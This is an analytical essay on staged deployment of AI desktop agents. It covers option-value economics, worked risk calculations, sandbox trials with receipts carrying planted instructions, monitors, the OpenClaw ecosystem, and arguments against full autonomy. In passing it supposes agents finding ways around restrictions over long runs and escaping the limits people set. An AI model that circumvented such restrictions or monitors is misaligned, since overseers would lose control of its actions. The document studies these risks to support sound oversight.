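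| Never delete | 0 | €0 |
| Delete now | 30 + 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 400 | €17 |
| Wait a month, then delete if the auditor has not asked | 0.9 × 30 | €27 |

A manager who compares only "delete now" with "never delete" will delete the mailboxes and expect to gain €17, even though waiting is €10 better. Henry proved more generally that people who replace an uncertain outcome with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

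Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the Arrow and Fisher model in a form that gives a simple rule. If B is the benefit of acting one period earlier, p the chance of a bad outcome and L the loss it causes, acting now is better only when

B > p × L

In the example, the expected loss from deleting the mail today is 0.1 × €400 = €40, which is more than €30, so the company should wait. If the chance of an audit were 5%, the expected loss would be €20 and the company should delete the mail today. Arrow and Fisher argued that a decision-maker should count the lost flexibility as a cost, but they never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

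The company can learn whether it needs the mail just by waiting, because its actions don't affect whether the auditor writes. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. With dependent learning, the information comes only from acting, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out what lies under the seabed. Learning about an agent's hidden flaws is often dependent, since a company has to use the agent to see how it files claims.

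Waiting alone is useless if no new information will arrive. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about ignorance that cannot be resolved. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some action is stronger when only action produces the information, and they ask how much action is needed. Staged deployment tries to get the information from reversible actions while postponing the irreversible ones.

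Operators can sometimes skip their own trial and learn from other people's use. A small firm, for example, might wait three months and read about other firms' accidents. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can deploy an AI system fully, run a pilot or wait. In his model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost.

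The theory has limits. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. For a desktop action, a definition can avoid much of this vagueness by stating which effects must be undone, by whom, at what cost and by when. A deeper problem remains, which is that delay is irreversible too. In the OECD's example of climate policy, waiting avoids spending that a government could not recover but allows warming that it may not be able to reverse.

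*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept a worse period now in exchange for a better one later. A business that may not survive the quarter without the agent's savings is in a roughly similar position.

### A two-quarter example

An invented example can show how much a first stage has to reveal. An agent with full rights earns 10 a quarter. It has a flaw with probability 0.2, and under full rights the flaw costs 100 once. Immediate release for two quarters therefore has an expected total of

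2 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 0

In a staged release, the agent has restricted rights in the first quarter and earns 4. If it has the flaw, the flaw causes a loss of 5 in that quarter, whether or not anyone traces the loss to it. Let q be the probability that the first stage reveals the flaw if the agent has it. If the operator sees the flaw, it causes no further loss, but the agent's rights stay restricted. Otherwise, the agent gets full rights in the second quarter.

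| Situation | Probability | First quarter | Second quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 0.8 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Flaw seen | 0.2q | 4 − 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Flaw missed | 0.2(1 − q) | 4 − 5 | 10 − 100 | −91 |

Staged total = 0.8 × 14 + 0.2q × 3 − 0.2(1 − q) × 91 = 18.8q − 7

Staging beats immediate release only if q is greater than 7 / 18.8, or about 0.37. The first stage costs 7, made up of 6 in lost earnings and 0.2 × 5 = 1 in expected losses from the flaw. If the stage reveals every flaw, it saves an expected 0.2 × (100 − 6) = 18.8, because the operator avoids a loss of 100 but gives up 6 by keeping the agent restricted in the second quarter.

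If the first stage reveals nothing, the operator is 7 worse off and then takes the same risk as before, so even a dull first stage must be informative. Its value depends on both the chance that the work triggers the flaw and the chance that someone then recognises it. If the stage triggers 60% of flaws and staff recognise 60% of those, the chance q that it reveals the flaw is 0.36, just too low to make the stage worthwhile.

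The operator could also keep the agent restricted for both quarters. If an unseen flaw adds another 5 in the second quarter, the expected total is 6 + q. Expanding the agent's rights after a clean first quarter is better than keeping it restricted only if q is above about 0.73. If q is between 0.37 and 0.73, a staged release is better than an immediate release, but a clean first quarter isn't enough reason to expand the agent's rights.

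The threshold at which staging beats immediate release depends on the assumptions. If the developer can repair the flaw before the second quarter, so that the agent gets full rights safely, the threshold falls from 0.37 to 0.35. If the flaw has a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the threshold rises to about 0.69. If that probability is below about 0.07, immediate release is better even if the first stage catches every flaw. This is an argument against staging an agent that many similar organisations have already used without trouble, provided they would have noticed any trouble.

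### Dull work and dangerous failures

Easy work may not trigger the flaw at all. If an agent spends a year working only on spreadsheets and makes no mistakes, q is still zero for any failure that involves email. It is also close to zero for prompt injection if none of the receipts the agent read contained malicious instructions.

The operator can avoid this by testing the agent on difficult situations in a sandbox, where even a dangerous mistake would harm no one. The agent could face an expired login, an ambiguous request, a receipt containing planted instructions and a payroll file of invented salaries. The "Submit" button would lead to a mock expenses site.

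The trial jobs also need to be as long as the real ones. OpenAI advises that tests reflect the kind of work a model will do and how long it will spend on it. Even many ten-minute trials are weak evidence about an agent that will work overnight, because it may forget an instruction or find a way around a restriction only after several hours.

In a related criticism, Tewari considers the common advice to "start small" incomplete unless the small start teaches the organisation something that carries over to the full system. Staff who practise on a mock site with different menus may learn mainly how to use the mock site.

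Even a good trial will miss some failures. A mock supplier cannot show how a real one will react to a mistaken email, and q stays low for rare failures however well the operator designs the trial. If those failures are also severe, the operator still needs fixed limits and permanent approvals.

### When small expansions add up

A series of cautious decisions can also lead to an agent that nobody would have approved. For example, an employer might let an agent read receipts in January, then add the rest of the mailbox in March, web browsing in May and messages to colleagues in July. By October, the agent also submits claims at night. Each expansion looks minor compared with what the agent could already do, but together they allow it to read private mail, contact people and spend money with nobody watching.

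Suppose each expansion of an agent's rights adds an independent 1% chance of a serious loss during the year. An employer that considers 1% acceptable each time could approve ten expansions and end up with a 9.6% risk (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The true figure may be higher, because rights can be more dangerous when combined.

OpenAI built its whole-job monitor to deal with the same problem within a single job, where each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. An operator can apply a similar check to an agent's rights by reviewing the full list at each expansion and limiting the total risk. With a limit of 3%, the operator could approve three expansions that each add 1%, but would have to remove a right or reduce its risk before approving a fourth.

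Rights that would have seemed reckless in January may be reasonable by October, because the employer may have refused them for lack of evidence and may now have plenty. A better test is whether the employer would approve the whole list today if it had to grant all the rights together from scratch. This test would also expose rights that the agent no longer uses.

### OpenClaw and competitive pressure

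Developers who move slowly worry that users will choose a less restrictive product. The obvious example is OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger started as a weekend project in November 2025. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that it became the fastest-growing project in the site's history. By 26 August 2026, it had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 81,000 forks (copies that other people can modify).

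Companies followed quickly. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, reports that nearly every major Chinese technology company launched an equivalent, including Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. The larger American developers have also kept expanding. In November 2026, the month of Google's Mac release, Anthropic widened testing of an agent called Duet and OpenAI expanded dots, according to The Tech Portal. Meta's Muse was then second among free apps in Apple's App Store, so the dispute over private messages two months earlier had evidently not deterred many people.

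OpenClaw became popular despite warnings from its own security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he said there was no perfectly secure way to set it up and that he would "by no means" give one of its agents unrestricted access to his own business. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies have warned staff not to install it on office devices.

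OpenClaw's maintainers face the same pressure. GitHub reports that users complained when the maintainers tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace, while looser restrictions could expose the project to security incidents. Steinberger said it was hard to balance convenience with a safe default.

None of this shows how many users a developer loses by being careful. OpenClaw is also free to modify, runs on the user's own device and works with models from different companies, any of which could explain its popularity. Stars do not measure regular use. But the concern is reasonable. If a user who is refused switches to a riskier agent, the careful developer has only moved the harm to another product, which weakens the claim that staging prevents more harm than it causes.

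The two-quarter example can include this effect. Suppose q is 0.6, which gives a staged total of 4.28 for each user who stays. Users who leave choose a rival that releases everything at once and has a flaw with probability 0.3, so their expected total is 20 − 30 = −10. If more than about 30% of users leave, the average across all users falls below zero, and immediate release by the careful developer would have been better for users as a group.

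A developer can reduce these losses by restricting only the actions that need it. Someone who wants help sorting 400 files is unlikely to stop using an agent because it asks before emptying the trash. Rules set by an employer or an operating system also help, because they apply to every agent on the computer, which reduces the advantage careless developers have.

Competition can also favour safety. Nvidia's NemoClaw is built on OpenClaw and adds security and privacy tools. OpenClaw has adopted some restrictions of its own. Its setup program now stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). These examples suggest that developers expect at least some users to want protection, but they don't suggest that the most protective product will win.

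### Annoying controls and idle abilities

Users may also keep using the agent but turn off its controls. The early testers in Help Net Security's report wanted to hide the new macOS indicator, and many Claude Code users already switch off permission checks. Without those controls, the stage protects nobody, and the operator loses the record that was supposed to justify the next expansion.

People are more likely to keep controls on if the controls don't interrupt them. For example, an agent with its own account on the computer cannot open the payroll folder, and the user doesn't have to click anything to keep it out. OpenAI deliberately made its first safeguards for the long-running model conservative, then kept adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This order is sensible, provided the developer checks that the safeguards still catch serious failures after each adjustment. If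 the adjustments take too long, users may turn the safeguards off before they improve.

Leaving an agent's abilities unused also causes losses. In the two-quarter example, each quarter of restriction means a loss of 6 if the agent has no flaw. These losses can fall on individuals as well as on companies seeking higher profits. For example, someone who cannot use a mouse may depend on another person to fill in forms until an agent is allowed to do it.

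Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between what its models could do unaided and what people let them do. According to The Decoder, the company cites a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 45 minutes.

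The comparison exaggerates the waste. METR's figure is based on how long the work takes a person, while the 45 minutes is the agent's running time. A 50% success rate would also be unacceptable for most unattended work on a live spreadsheet. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have made similar claims about unused ability, and all three companies gain when people use agents more. Still, some caution is probably excessive, especially for reversible work.

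A pilot with no defined end can keep a good agent restricted indefinitely. Milestones help prevent this by obliging the operator to expand the agent's rights once the evidence supports it. The operator should therefore set a date for reviewing the evidence, without promising that the agent will pass.

Tewari gives another reason not to rush. In his model, a company that fully deploys today may capture only part of the improvement in later AI models, because it has built its work around the current one. Faster progress can therefore make a pilot followed by a later commitment more attractive than immediate deployment. This could apply to an employer that redesigns its whole expenses process around one agent, but much less to someone who can switch agents in an afternoon. The argument is theoretical and leaves out competition, so it doesn't address the worry about losing users to OpenClaw.

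### The case against full autonomy

Most of these objections concern how fast an agent should gain rights. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to the destination. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. They place it at the top of five levels:

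| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of the program's paths to follow |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Mitchell and colleagues compared the levels by reviewing research, products, surveys and news reports, and considering how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They found possible benefits for some, such as efficiency and help for users, but risks to safety, privacy and security grew as people gave up control. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can reach, so they can, for instance, block communication with outsiders. An agent that can write and run any code may create a route they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear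 benefit in full autonomy that would justify this risk, and prefer systems that leave people some control.

On this view, a staged programme can succeed at every step and still end badly. Each stage without problems becomes a reason to remove another human check, while people rarely record when a check works. An agent with a long enough record of success might eventually operate without any human checks.

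The conclusion is more convincing for some agents than others, because Mitchell and colleagues define the top level of autonomy in two ways. Their table includes any model that creates and executes new code. By that standard, an agent that writes a short script to fill in ten fields is fully autonomous, even inside a disposable virtual machine. In the text, they add the condition "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude this agent. The narrower definition fits their argument better, since the danger they describe comes from an agent escaping the limits people set.

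Their evidence is also qualitative. They reason about how risks change with autonomy but do not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. To show the value of human judgement, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which US computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. Those people had independent information and a strong reason to use it. An operator approving the two-hundredth prompt of the afternoon has neither, so human approval does not guarantee the same protection.

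Some researchers want full autonomy because they think it could help explain human intelligence or correct for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. This leaves open how much control would be enough and whether people could keep it over a system more capable than themselves.

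For desktop work, staged deployment is compatible with their position if there is an upper limit on the agent's autonomy. Even in its last stage, the receipts agent works in multiple steps within limits that a person set and can withdraw. Before the first stage, the operator should write down the upper limit, including which actions will always need approval, because a year of good results can make the remaining limits look unnecessary.
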